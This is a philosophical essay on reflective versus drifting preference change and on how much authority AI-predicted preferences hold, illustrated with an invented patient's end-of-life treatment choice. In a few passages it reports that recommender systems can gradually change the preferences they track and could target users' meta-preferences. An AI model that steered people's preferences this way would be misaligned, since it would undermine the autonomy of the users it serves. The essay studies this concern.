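# Reflective and Drifting Preference Change, and the Authority of Predicted Preferences

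## Preferences, how they change, and what it is to predict them

People come to want different things over their lives. They may learn something or think a matter through, age or habit may shift their preferences without their noticing, or someone may deliberately influence them. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about how to describe such changes and which of them others ought to respect. AI researchers took up these questions more recently, because software can now infer people's preferences from what they write, click and buy, and can also change those preferences.

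Ana, an invented patient, tells her doctor at 60 that if she falls gravely ill she wants every treatment that might prolong her life. At 70 she prefers comfort care, which relieves pain and distress without trying to extend life. Some years later a stroke leaves her unable to speak or follow a conversation. She then catches pneumonia, and the hospital has to decide whether to put her on a ventilator. Because her two preferences conflict, somebody has to decide whether her change at 70 should count. The hospital also runs a computer model on decades of her emails and medical records, and it predicts that she would want comfort care. Does that prediction give her doctors any reason to withhold the ventilator?

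Most older people do not change their minds as Ana did, but plenty do. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used survey data on 5,646 older Americans who had reported at least twice whether their living will (a document recording wishes about future treatment) included a request to limit care. Within eight years, 700 of them, about 12%, had changed that preference. In a much smaller study of frail people, *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, participants said three times in 24 weeks how important various goals were to them. The importance of being comfortable stayed the same for 54 of 63 people, but the importance of extending life, the goal on which Ana changes her mind, stayed the same for only 33 of 54. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences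 over time*, reviewed 40 studies of this sort and found that most measured how often people's treatment preferences change, while only a handful collected people's own accounts of why. Ana's doctors need to know what kind of change hers was, and a count of changes gives them little help with that.

### Preference and choice

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and compares one thing with another. A choice is an action that may or may not express a preference. In the encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna can take the last apple in the bowl or have no dessert. She takes nothing, out of politeness, but would have taken the apple if the bowl had also held an orange. Anyone who inferred her tastes from her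 behaviour alone would wrongly conclude that she did not like apples.

Some economists reject this separation. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without referring to states of mind, and some of his successors still treat a preference as shorthand for a pattern of choices. Their opponents reply that people have preferences about things they could never choose between, such as which lottery prize to win. Ana's case is easier to describe if preferences are states of mind, because after the stroke she makes no choices about treatment, but people still want to know what she prefers.

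A basic preference is for something for its own sake, and a derived preference follows from basic preferences together with beliefs about what the options lead to. Suppose, with made-up scores, that Ana values going home alive but frail at 100, a comfortable death at 40, and months of unconsciousness on machines at 0. At 60 she believes that intensive treatment would get her home six times in ten and leave her on machines otherwise. Treatment is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 to her, against 40 for comfort care, so she prefers treatment. At 70 she has a failing heart and learns that the chance of getting home is down to two in ten. Treatment is now worth 20, so she prefers comfort care, although her ranking of the outcomes has not changed.

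If the odds stay at six in ten but the value she places on going home frail falls from 100 to 30, below that of a comfortable death, treatment is worth 18 and she again prefers comfort care. This time a basic preference has changed, though someone who saw only her choices could not tell the two cases apart.

Decision theory handles the story about the odds easily. In a model that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1977, the value of an option X is the average value of all the ways the world could be if X came true, weighted by their probability:

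$$U(X)=\sum_{w \in X} P(w\mid X)\,u(w)$$

When a person learns something, the probabilities P change but the underlying values u do not, so the model can't represent the story in which going home loses its appeal. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in the same year that it doesn't need to. On their account, even addiction and fashion come from stable preferences combined with changing prices and incomes. If they were right, every change in Ana would really be a change in her information or her means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that this can cover all cases, including the ordinary experience of outgrowing what one loved as a child.

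### How Ana might have come to prefer comfort care

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of building AI systems to satisfy preferences, lists five ways preferences change: adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition. Any of these could have led Ana to the same preference.

Ana may have learned something, such as the news about her heart. Or she might spend two weeks in intensive care at 68 and find out how much she hates it, which teaches her more about herself than about medicine. Learning can change basic preferences as well as derived ones, because people who discover what they find pleasant or unbearable may come to value different things for their own sake. But news can also change someone through shock alone. A friend's death on a ward might put Ana off hospitals for good without giving her any reason to think that treatment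 would go badly for her.

Ana may have changed her preference by reflecting, without learning any new facts. She has always told her friends that a life without conversation would be no life for her. She then notices that her standing request for every treatment could leave her in that condition, and she withdraws it. Reflective change, in the broad sense, includes this case and most of the cases of learning, because her own learning or reasoning explains why she now wants something else.

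In drift, a preference changes without reflection and without anyone steering it. Ana's desire to fight fades over the years, and when her doctor asks why at 70, she can only say that she doesn't want all that any more. Habit, mood and physical ageing can all cause this. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how preferences change as people interact with AI, older people tend to give more weight to emotional stability and close relationships, and time alone can change a preference even when information and outcomes stay the same. The shift that comes with age may not always be drift, since some of it may come from people reasoning sensibly about having fewer years left.

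Adaptation is a change in preferences in response to what is available. Suppose the nearest hospital closes its intensive care unit when Ana is 63, and over the following years she stops wanting the intensive care she could no longer have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the idea from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, and the worrying examples involve people in oppressive circumstances. But adaptation could as easily have made Ana want intensive care more. Robinson and colleagues point out that patients may adapt to illness as it progresses, which makes it hard for them to predict how they will feel in a given state of health. A person who dreads a wheelchair at 60 may mind it much less at 70.

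Volition means changing one's preferences on purpose. Ana decides she does not want to die frightened, so she volunteers at a hospice and takes up meditation to become someone who can let go. After some years, she has become that person. She had a reason to attempt the change, but that alone does not make her new preference better informed than her old one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences changed by drift or volition are in no sense better informed than the ones they replaced.

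A sixth route, manipulation, needs a second person, who steers someone's preferences by going around their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics that include exaggerating the drawbacks of an option and making someone feel guilty for preferring it. Ana's nephew, who will inherit her house, uses both. He tells her that patients on ventilators feel as though they are drowning, an exaggeration that gives her a false premise to reason from. He also sighs about what her care would cost the family, which makes her feel guilty but hardly involves her reasoning.

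Actual preference changes will often mix reflection and drift, and some apparent changes are not meaningful changes at all. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people over several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and some reversed their choice on the same pair within days. Tiredness or inattention can cause such a reversal, and so can a real change of view. Keswani and colleagues argue that whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values.

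*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* calls for AI systems that neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor hinder legitimate ones. If a hospital held Ana to what she said at 60, it would protect her from her nephew, but it would also overrule her if she had changed her mind by thinking the matter through.

### What a model could predict about her

A predicted preference is what a model or another person infers that someone wants, will want or would want. At 60, Ana could have asked a model to predict her preferences at 70. Anyone could then check the prediction by asking her at 70.

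After Ana's stroke, her doctors want to know what she would choose now if she were able. A surrogate tries to work this out under the standard of substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. A patient preference predictor is a statistical or AI model that infers the same thing. Nobody can check the answer in Ana's case. Developers can test their method on people who can still reply and hope that it also works for patients who can't. The phrase "if she were able" can also be read in more than one way, since an Ana who woke for ten lucid minutes and understood her condition might not agree with the Ana of the week before the stroke.

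A model could instead try to predict her idealised preference, which is what she would want with full information and after flawless reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes such preferences as formed "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". No one has ever finished reflecting in this way, so there are no known idealised preferences to check predictions against. According to the encyclopedia, there is also no easy way to get from someone's actual preferences to their idealised ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nevertheless describe how an AI system might attempt something close to this, by modelling how a person reasons and inferring what they would want if they thought harder.

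These predictions can all be correct and still disagree. Suppose Ana believes that people who go on a ventilator never come off it, when in fact most patients with her kind of pneumonia breathe on their own within two weeks. She would refuse a ventilator if she could choose now, but accept one if she knew the facts. A month after successful treatment, she may be worn out and want no more hospital care. A doctor who is told only that a model is "accurate about what Ana wants" doesn't know which of these preferences it predicts accurately.

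Machine prediction of this general kind already exists. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life each would prefer. The stories differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model's pick predicted a person's choice better than another person's pick did. This is a weak test, because the other person was answering for themselves, not trying to guess the choice as a spouse or old friend might. The experiment also concerns choices that participants could make and report, and only for such choices can predictions be checked.

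### A guess and an order

Suppose you are late for lunch, and a friend who has eaten with you for years correctly tells the waiter that you will have the soup. Her guess has evidential weight, meaning that it helps to show what you want, so a waiter who hopes to please you now has better grounds for bringing soup. When you arrive and order the soup yourself, the waiter learns very little more about your tastes, but you have now asked him for it. Your order has normative authority, the power to give others a reason to act just because of whose preference or choice it is, whether or not it is wise.

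The difference is clearest when you order badly. If you order oysters, which made you ill last month, a friend who has an excellent record of predicting what you enjoy can protest, and the waiter will still bring them. A better-informed friend's guess could outweigh hers, but in an ordinary restaurant nobody's guess outweighs your order. Orders are also evidence, since people mostly ask for what they like, but the strength of that evidence varies. Erna's polite refusal was almost no evidence of her taste in fruit, and her host still had no right to put the apple on her plate.

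Evidential weight can concern what someone wants or what is good for them, and the two are easily confused. In *Like it or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) say this happens in research on recommender systems, the software that selects what people see on shopping and media sites. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, even though researchers usually describe these systems as finding items that are good for users by estimating their preferences.

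In Ana's case, the refusal of ventilation she signed at 70 is like the order, and the model's output is like the friend's guess. People disagree about how much the two differ. Someone who thinks Ana's preferences bind her doctors even if she never voiced them will give an accurate prediction a large role, because the doctors can use it to learn the preferences that bind them. Someone who thinks only her own decision can bind them will treat the same prediction as information, perhaps very good information, for whoever has to decide for her.

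How a preference formed affects how much a prediction of it is worth. In the nephew's case, the model's data include two years of messages in which Ana repeats his stories about drowning, and it predicts that she would choose comfort care. If she woke for a minute she would say the same, so the prediction is correct, but doctors who follow it may be carrying out the nephew's plan. The model would be just as accurate if he had invented everything he told her. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that approaches that work only with preferences tend to treat every change as equally valid, because they usually leave out the details that would justify some changes and not others. A predictor can even influence preferences itself, as the nephew did. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe how recommender systems can gradually change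 the preferences they track by nudging people towards certain material.

Drift is a less clear-cut case than manipulation. A model might correctly predict that Ana prefers comfort care, when that preference developed gradually without her noticing and she could give no reason for it. Some think this makes the preference a poor guide to a decision about her life. Others will answer that her love of the sea may have developed the same way, and nobody proposes to ignore that. Even if a preference was formed well, how much weight a prediction of it deserves remains an open question. Ana may have reasoned her way to comfort care very carefully at 70 and told no one. Her preference would then be as well founded as a preference can be, but her doctors would still only be inferring it.

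## The view that a change is reflective when learning or reasoning explains it

Suppose Ana's doctors knew exactly why she came to prefer comfort care. On one view, her change was reflective if new information or better reasoning explains it and her basic preferences stayed the same. In that case, she wanted the same basic things at 70 as at 60 but had a better idea of how to get them.

Doctors who follow a preference that changed in this way don't have to side with the older Ana against the younger one. If she had known at 60 what she knew at 70, she would have preferred comfort care then, so her younger self has no complaint. The doctors also don't have to judge whether her values are good. The view also fits standard decision theory. The decision theorists Dietrich and List (2011) write in *A model of non-informational preference change* that political scientists and economists usually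 assume people revise their preferences among options only by learning. (People who change only by learning can't predict which way it will move them on average, which matters for changes they can foresee.) Dietrich and List find the assumption elegant but too narrow, because some experiences change people without informing them.

### One refusal, two explanations

This example uses a new set of made-up scores for Ana and includes an outcome she thinks much worse than a comfortable death. Recovery is worth 100 to her, long dependence on machines and carers −50, and comfort care 20. At age 60, she believes treatment gives her a 0.6 chance of recovery and otherwise leaves her dependent. Treatment then scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40, so she prefers it to comfort care. Later she learns that her heart is failing and the chance of recovery is only 0.2. Treatment now scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8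 × (−50) = −20, so she prefers comfort care.

Now suppose her heart is fine and the chance stays at 0.6. Over ten years Ana comes to dread dependence more, for no reason she could name, until it scores −110. Treatment is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−110) = 16, and again she prefers comfort care. On this view, the change caused by the news about her heart is reflective, and the change caused by the growing dread is unreflective.

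Ana's refusal looks the same under either explanation, but her doctors could tell them apart by finding out whether she would still refuse without the bad news. Suppose the clinic phones to say that it mixed up two patients' scans and her heart is healthy. If the bad news alone explained her change, the value of treatment to her returns to 40 and she wants the ventilator again. But if her dread had also grown in the meantime, the value rises only to 16 and she still refuses. A doctor can test this without a real mix-up by asking what she would want if the odds were still six in ten.

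| What happened to Ana | Chance of recovery | Score for dependence | Score for treatment | Score after withdrawing the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news only | 0.2 | −50 | −20 | 40, so she wants treatment again |
| Growing dread only | 0.6 | −110 | 16 | No news to withdraw |
| Some of each | 0.5 | −70 | 15 | 32, so she wants treatment again |
| Both in full | 0.2 | −110 | −68 | 16, so she still refuses |

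The results are harder to interpret when the news and the dread both contribute. When the chance falls only to 0.5 and the score for dependence only to −70, neither shift alone would have changed her mind, but together they do. Withdrawing the news restores her preference for treatment, as would curing the dread, so anyone who calls this change reflective has to explain why they attribute it to the news. In the bottom row, the news alone would have been enough to change her mind, yet withdrawing it does nothing because the dread keeps her new preference in place. Withdrawing information restores a preference only if the information was necessary for the change, so a preference that fails to return doesn't show that the information played no part.

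A more exact question is what odds would change her mind. Write *r*, *d* and *c* for her scores for recovery, dependence and comfort care. She switches to treatment when the chance of recovery rises above

$$p^*=\frac{c-d}{r-d}$$

Ana's switching point at 60 is 70/150, or about 0.47. News about her heart doesn't change it, but growing dread raises it to 130/210, or about 0.62. A doctor who asked for her switching point at 60 and again at 70 could therefore tell that her values had changed, but not which value, because a rise in the score for comfort care from 20 to 43 would give nearly the same answer. This assumes that Ana believes the odds the doctor asks her to imagine.

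Withdrawal also helps with news that works by shock. If the friend whose death put Ana off hospitals turns out to be alive, her dread may well remain. (People sometimes cling to a belief after its source has collapsed, so plain stubbornness can produce the same result.)

A defender of the view can redescribe almost any drift in values as learning. Suppose Ana never had a settled score for dependence. At 60 she thought she was equally likely to find it bearable (10) or wretched (−110), so her expected score was −50. Two weeks in intensive care at 68 convince her that it is wretched, and her score drops to −110. The scores match those in the case of growing dread, but here no basic preference has changed. Stigler and Becker's project of explaining all changes of taste with stable preferences depends on redescriptions like this one.

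Such redescriptions are easy to come up with, but a doctor can sometimes check them. Suppose a nurse tells Ana that her ward was short of staff that month and much noisier than most. This should make Ana think a little better of dependence if she had been learning from her stay, but it probably won't if the stay had simply frightened her.

### Thinking again with the same facts

Ana's preference could also change through reasoning, without any new information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend modelling people as resource-rational, meaning that they make sensible use of limited time and attention. One such model explains why people dwell on extreme events by assuming that they judge an option from a small sample of its possible outcomes.

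Suppose that everything Ana's doctors have told her implies a 0.4 chance of recovery. Treatment is then worth 10, and comfort care would suit her better. But she pictures only three ways that treatment could go. If each has a 0.4 chance of being a recovery, she will picture at least two recoveries about 35% of the time, and then she will prefer treatment. If she pictured a hundred futures, she would make this mistake less than 10% of the time. Thinking longer can therefore reverse her preference while her information and her scores stay the same. The view rightly counts this change as reflective, because better reasoning explains it and she wants nothing new for its own sake.

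Many AI systems that learn from people's choices rely on a cruder assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, under which people tend to pick the better option but slip at random:

$$P(c)\propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here *c* is an option, the expectation is its average score, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If treatment scored 40, comfort care scored 20 and β was 0.05, Ana would choose comfort care 27% of the time even though nothing about her had changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic, so a model should describe how people come to make them. They favour models that can infer a person's goals even from failed plans, and that give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought.

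If an observer can explain a choice as an error, though, many different basic preferences will fit it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a bias towards simple explanations can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences, but hope that realistic limits on time and memory will narrow the possibilities. Until that works, an observer who says that Ana's basic preferences never changed may be restating an assumption of the model.

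Reasoning can also change what a person takes into account. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, distinguish information-based deliberation, which changes beliefs about what will happen, from reason-based deliberation, which changes which considerations motivate a person. They give the example of a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. He may have acquired new beliefs, but the main difference is that other people's needs now motivate him.

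In their model a person ranks options by only some of their properties, the motivationally salient ones, which are those she focuses on when she forms her preferences. Call the set of these properties *M*. She also has a weighing relation, a ranking of combinations of properties. She likes option *x* at least as much as option *y* when the salient properties of *x* make up a combination that ranks at least as high as the one *y* has:

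$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P\in M : x \text{ has } P\} \ge \{P\in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, illustrate this with cakes. When someone considers both sweetness and health, she ranks a sweet and healthy cake first, then one that is only healthy, then one that is only sweet, then one that is neither. When she thinks only about sweetness, she prefers the sweet, unhealthy cake to the healthy one that isn't sweet. Her preference reverses once health also occurs to her, though she has learned nothing about either cake and weighs sweetness against health as she always did.

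Ana's change can follow the same pattern. At 60 she considers only whether an option might prolong her life, so she prefers treatment. At 70 she remembers what she has always told her friends about a life without conversation. Comfort care would let her keep talking to them for the rest of her life, while treatment might leave her unable to talk. If she ranks conversation above length of life, and always would have if asked, she now prefers comfort care.

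The model places two conditions on a person's preferences. She must be indifferent between options that have the same salient properties, and a newly salient property that neither option has must not change her preference between them. Dietrich and List prove that a single, unchanging weighing relation can account for all her preferences exactly when she meets both conditions. They assume that if two sets of considerations can each motivate her, so can the considerations common to both. Suppose Ana starts to care whether treatments are experimental, and then reverses her preference between two treatments that are not. This looks like a counterexample, but Dietrich and List would suspect that some other property had become salient at the same time. They may often be right, but allowing this reply makes the model hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which situations make which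 properties salient.

The model is in tension with the claim that basic preferences stay fixed, because Ana's preferences among fully described outcomes change in it and only the weighing relation stays the same. A defender of the view can reply that the weighing relation, which is itself a ranking, was her real basic preference. On this reply, her change counts as reflective because she started attending to something that already mattered to her.

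But attention can shift for poor reasons too. Dietrich and List include the framing of a question among the contexts that can change which properties are salient, and their *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) develops the model for people whose salient properties differ from one choice to the next. Ana's nephew might keep bringing up tubes and bedpans until she can think of little else. The change in *M* could be the same as if she had come to focus on them by herself.

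Dietrich and List can explain what went wrong by separating the reasons that do move a person from those that ought to. On their account, a preference is justified when the right considerations produced it and the person weighed them acceptably, but they rely on other theories to determine which considerations are right. A doctor who applied this standard to Ana would have to judge her values, which the view was supposed to make unnecessary.

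The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the model can identify a person's reasons. For example, someone may prefer coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, when the coffee happens to come in red cups and the tea in blue. A theorist who says that only the colour of the cup is salient will predict the choice just as well, although colour isn't the person's reason. One can test this by swapping the cups. A doctor can do something similar by asking Ana whether she would accept a ventilator that left her able to speak. If she still refuses, conversation was not her whole reason. This applies the withdrawal test to a consideration instead of a fact. The test is more limited here because Ana can't return to a state in which conversation had never crossed her mind, whereas she can suppose that her heart is sound.

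### True stories from the nephew

This time the nephew doesn't exaggerate. He knows of ten people who had the treatment Ana is considering, of whom six recovered and four stayed dependent. He tells her about all four who stayed dependent and only one who recovered. Ana takes the five as a fair sample, puts her chance of recovery at one in five, scores treatment at −20 and prefers comfort care, as the nephew wanted. New information explains her change, and her basic preferences haven't changed. If she forgot the stories, she would want treatment again. The change counts as reflective by every standard discussed so far.

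A defender can reply that Ana reasoned badly because she should have asked how he picked his stories. If she had known he was looking for failures, she would have learned almost nothing from four sad stories, because he could find four failures among ten patients whether treatment worked for six of them or only two. This reply is correct, but it sets a very high standard. People ordinarily believe what their relatives tell them without asking how the relatives chose it. If that counted as bad reasoning, many changes that look reflective would not count as reflective.

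Another repair is to keep the nephew's stories and supply the ones he left out. When Ana hears about the other five recoveries, her estimate climbs back to six in ten and she wants treatment. Her preference for comfort care was one that more information would have undone. (The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test of desires along these lines, with full information in place of five more stories.)

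The problem with this repair is that everyone who informs Ana leaves something out. In a ten-minute appointment, her doctor might mention four of the hundreds of facts she knows about ventilators, and a different four might have left Ana wanting treatment. Few people would say the doctor manipulated her. The doctor was trying to help Ana decide, whereas the nephew was trying to make the decision for her, but we can't detect that difference by examining Ana's beliefs or how she reasons from them.

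### Reasoning about what to want

In his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), the philosopher Henry Richardson argued that people can deliberate about the things they want for their own sake. He said they often do this by specifying them, which means making a vague aim more definite so that it fits with their other aims. If basic preferences had to stay fixed, people could reason only about how to get what they want.

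For most of her life Ana has wanted to live long and to be someone her friends can talk to, and she has wanted each for its own sake. She saw no conflict between the two at 60, but at 70 she sees that there might be one and asks herself what she wanted a long life for. She decides that she wants the years in which she can still know the people she loves and answer them. Years of silent dependence no longer serve anything she wants, and their score drops from −50 to −110.

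Arithmetically, this is the same shift that growing dread produced. Anyone who holds that basic preferences stay fixed has to call both changes unreflective, which seems wrong about a woman who can explain in detail why dependence now matters more to her. A defender can answer that she only discovered what she had wanted all along. But she might have thought just as carefully and decided that she wanted to see how things turn out for as long as possible, even in silence. Her preferences at 60 did not settle which of these she meant. More plausibly, her reasoning changed what she wants, even though it could have led her elsewhere. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change the weighing relation itself, and if Richardson is right, it probably can.

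The philosopher Agnes Callard goes further in *Aspiration* (2018). She considers people who work towards a value they can't yet properly see. For example, a student takes a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music. She can't yet give the reasons of someone who loves it, and she isn't there just for the grade. Callard argues that the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates the fuller reason she hopes to have later. Callard also holds that coming to love music in this way is a rational process and a kind of learning.

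Ana's years of volunteering at the hospice look like what Callard calls aspiration. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would class them as volition, and one of their examples, practising an art form to appreciate it better, is very close to Callard's music student. But they deny that volition leaves anyone better informed, so they and Callard disagree about whether Ana had anything to find out.

Suppose Ana has a twin who joins a group of patients determined to fight their illness to the end. After some years the twin is as sure as Ana that she now sees something she used to miss. If opposite practices both produce this conviction, it is poor evidence that either sister saw anything. Someone who sides with Callard can reply that aspiration sometimes fails. Some students drop out of music classes because they can't hear what others value in the music, and some hospice volunteers presumably come away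 more frightened. A practice that can fail in this way may be more than self-persuasion. This reply is more convincing for music than for dying, because patients who let go can't later say whether it was right.

Part of the dispute is easier to settle, because hospice work also teaches facts. Ana may have learned that most of the deaths there are calm, or that nurses can usually control the pain. A doctor could ask whether she would still prefer comfort care if those things were false. If she wouldn't, much of her change was ordinary learning, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' claim doesn't apply to that part. If she would, those facts don't fully explain her change. Callard thinks reasoning can explain the rest, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it can't.

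Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't conclude that anyone should resist such a change. They want an AI assistant to let a person's values grow through reflection, volition "or even drift", as long as the change takes an acceptable form. A doctor who agreed with them could still follow the preference Ana had when she came home from the hospice, but would need a reason other than her now being better informed.

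## The view that a change counts when the person endorses it

A doctor who wants to follow the preference Ana had when she came home from the hospice could cite her approval of the change, which is a simpler reason than new information. Ana had wanted to become someone who could let go, and she is glad that she did. On the view that a change counts when the person endorses it, her approval is enough. She might approve of the new preference, of the way she came to have it, or of both.

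This view gives different answers in some cases from the view that a change counts when it comes from learning or reasoning. If Ana's wish to fight fades over ten years for no reason she can name, and at 70 she likes the calmer woman she has become, the change is drift but still counts. If she reasons her way to comfort care without a mistake but is ashamed of the result, because she has always admired people who fight to the end, the change is reflective but may not count.

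### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The idea goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt distinguished desires to do something (first-order desires) from desires to have a certain desire (second-order desires). In one of his examples, retold in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, a psychologist who treats drug addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug so that she can understand her patients. She doesn't want the craving to move her to take the drug.

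Frankfurt focused on people who want a particular desire to move them to act, and he called this kind of wanting a second-order volition. An unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to stay clean, and he wants the desire to stay clean to determine what he does. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he rejects. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them moves him.

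On this account, Ana's preference for comfort care at 70 counts if she wants it to govern what happens to her, rather than experiencing it as the addict experiences his craving. If she says "I know I'd refuse the ventilator, but that's the depression, and I wish I didn't feel this way", she has the preference but doesn't endorse it.

Frankfurt also cares whether Ana brought her desires into agreement herself. In a passage quoted in notes at Pomona College, he describes someone who senses that the agreement is "not his own doing but only a happy chance", and says this person lacks freedom of the will. Ana is close to this description if she merely drifts into a preference she happens to like. Her years at the hospice seem to meet Frankfurt's standard better, because she set out to bring her desires into agreement.

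People have never examined most of what they want. Ana loves the sea but has never asked herself whether she wants to love it, so it is unclear how Frankfurt's account applies to that desire. Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar account in the 1970s and 1980s, came to describe autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order preferences and then accept them or try to change them. On his account, Ana can be autonomous in loving the sea as long as she is able to examine that love and accept it or try to change it. After the stroke she can no longer do this for any of her preferences, so her doctors have to rely on what she endorsed, or could have examined, before the stroke.

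On accounts like these, the doctors don't have to judge whether comfort care is wise. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes an approach on which a person can be autonomous whatever her values are, provided she accepts them on her own. He contrasts it with one on which a person may lack autonomy because her values are clearly bad for her.

### Preferences about how preferences change

Frankfurt was writing about desires a person has at one time. Applying his idea to change requires asking what people want their future preferences to be and how they want to arrive at them. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences are or will be, from preference-change preferences, which are about how those preferences form.

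Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give everyday examples of preferences about preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. They point out that someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it, so how people judge a present preference doesn't determine what they want to prefer in the future.

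Ana could also give one kind of approval without the other. She might be content to prefer comfort care but angry that her nephew frightened her into it. Or she might dislike her new preference but have no complaint about the honest conversation with her doctor that led to it.

Franklin and colleagues review guidance from ethicists and legal scholars, including a proposed right not to be manipulated. They conclude that there is strong reason to prefer that one's preferences change in ways that are not manipulative and that serve one's interests and goals. This is a claim about what people should prefer, which may differ from what they do prefer. If Ana once begged a friend to trick her out of smoking by any means available, she wanted to be manipulated. Someone who still objects to the trick is relying on a standard other than her approval.

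Approval also doesn't always take priority over an ordinary preference that conflicts with it. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one. If Ana dreads the ventilator intensely but is a little ashamed of refusing it, her doctors would need a good reason to act on the shame rather than the dread.

Ana may also endorse a change at one time and not at another. She wanted to become calmer both before and while she volunteered at the hospice, and she was glad afterwards, so she endorsed that change throughout. If she had instead moved in with her nephew hoping to become less stubborn, and later hated how docile she had become, she would have endorsed the change only beforehand. If a woman would have been appalled at 60 to hear that her wish to fight would fade, but is relieved at 70 that it did, she endorses the change only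 afterwards.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender system could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask permission before showing the item. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it.

The 2026 paper *Constructive Alignment* proposes asking at the end. It treats reflective endorsement as a limit on how dissatisfied a person may be, looking back, with everything that happened:

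$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here τ is the whole course of events, including the changes in the person, and θ with the subscript *T* is her preference state at the final time *T*. *D* is high if, judging from that final state, she thinks some readily available revision of events would have been better. The tolerance ε is how much of this dissatisfaction the designers are willing to accept.

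The proposal does not specify how to measure dissatisfaction. One simple measure would be the gap between the person's score for what actually happened and their score for the best available revision. If Ana at 70 scores her last ten years at 60, and would score the best revision, the same years without her nephew's stories, at 75, the gap is 15. That is within a tolerance of 20 but exceeds a tolerance of 10.

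*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the result depends on which time counts as final, and mentions the alternative of requiring endorsement over a whole window of time. The choice matters a great deal for someone who is dying. Ana might be satisfied at 70, regret her refusal at 72 when a grandchild is born, and be satisfied again at 74. After the stroke she can't report any evaluation, so somebody has to decide which earlier moment to treat as final.

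### Which Ana to ask

Neither the earlier nor the later Ana is an impartial judge of the change. In the made-up scores from before, Ana at 60 rates treatment at 40 and comfort care at 20. Anything that later led her to refuse treatment would leave her with an outcome she now rates 20 points lower. Her preference for treatment therefore gives her a reason to oppose the change before she knows how it would happen. If her doctors ask her at 60 whether she approves of coming to prefer comfort care, they may learn little more than if they asked which of the two she prefers.

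At 70, after her dread of dependence has grown, she rates comfort care at 20 and treatment at 16. By these ratings, going back to her old preference would leave her 4 points worse off, so she has a reason to approve of having changed. Endorsement adds something to an ordinary preference only when the two can conflict, as they do in the unwilling addict.

Asking the later Ana creates a worse problem. Suppose the nephew does more than frighten her. For years he tells her that only a selfish woman would cling to life at her family's expense, until she refuses the ventilator, is proud of refusing, and thanks him for helping her grow up. Looking back from 70, she has no dissatisfaction. If he had been clumsier, he might have changed her preference about treatment but left her resenting how he did it, and then her final evaluation would have counted against him. If the standard is only her final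 approval, a more thorough manipulator meets it more easily.

One could try to exclude this by asking whether she approves of her own approval. People do have attitudes at this level; Franklin and colleagues suggest that the wish to be consistent in one's ethical views is a third-order preference. But the nephew could have shaped her third-order attitude too, or it could have drifted, and checking it would require a fourth level. Philosophers call this the regress objection to hierarchical accounts.

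Ashton and Franklin's practical answer is that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant across the road may change what a person wants for lunch without changing their wish to be someone who eats healthily. That seems right in this case, but they add that chronic illness, which Ana has, can change people's meta-preferences. They also concede that a recommender system could target the meta-preferences themselves.

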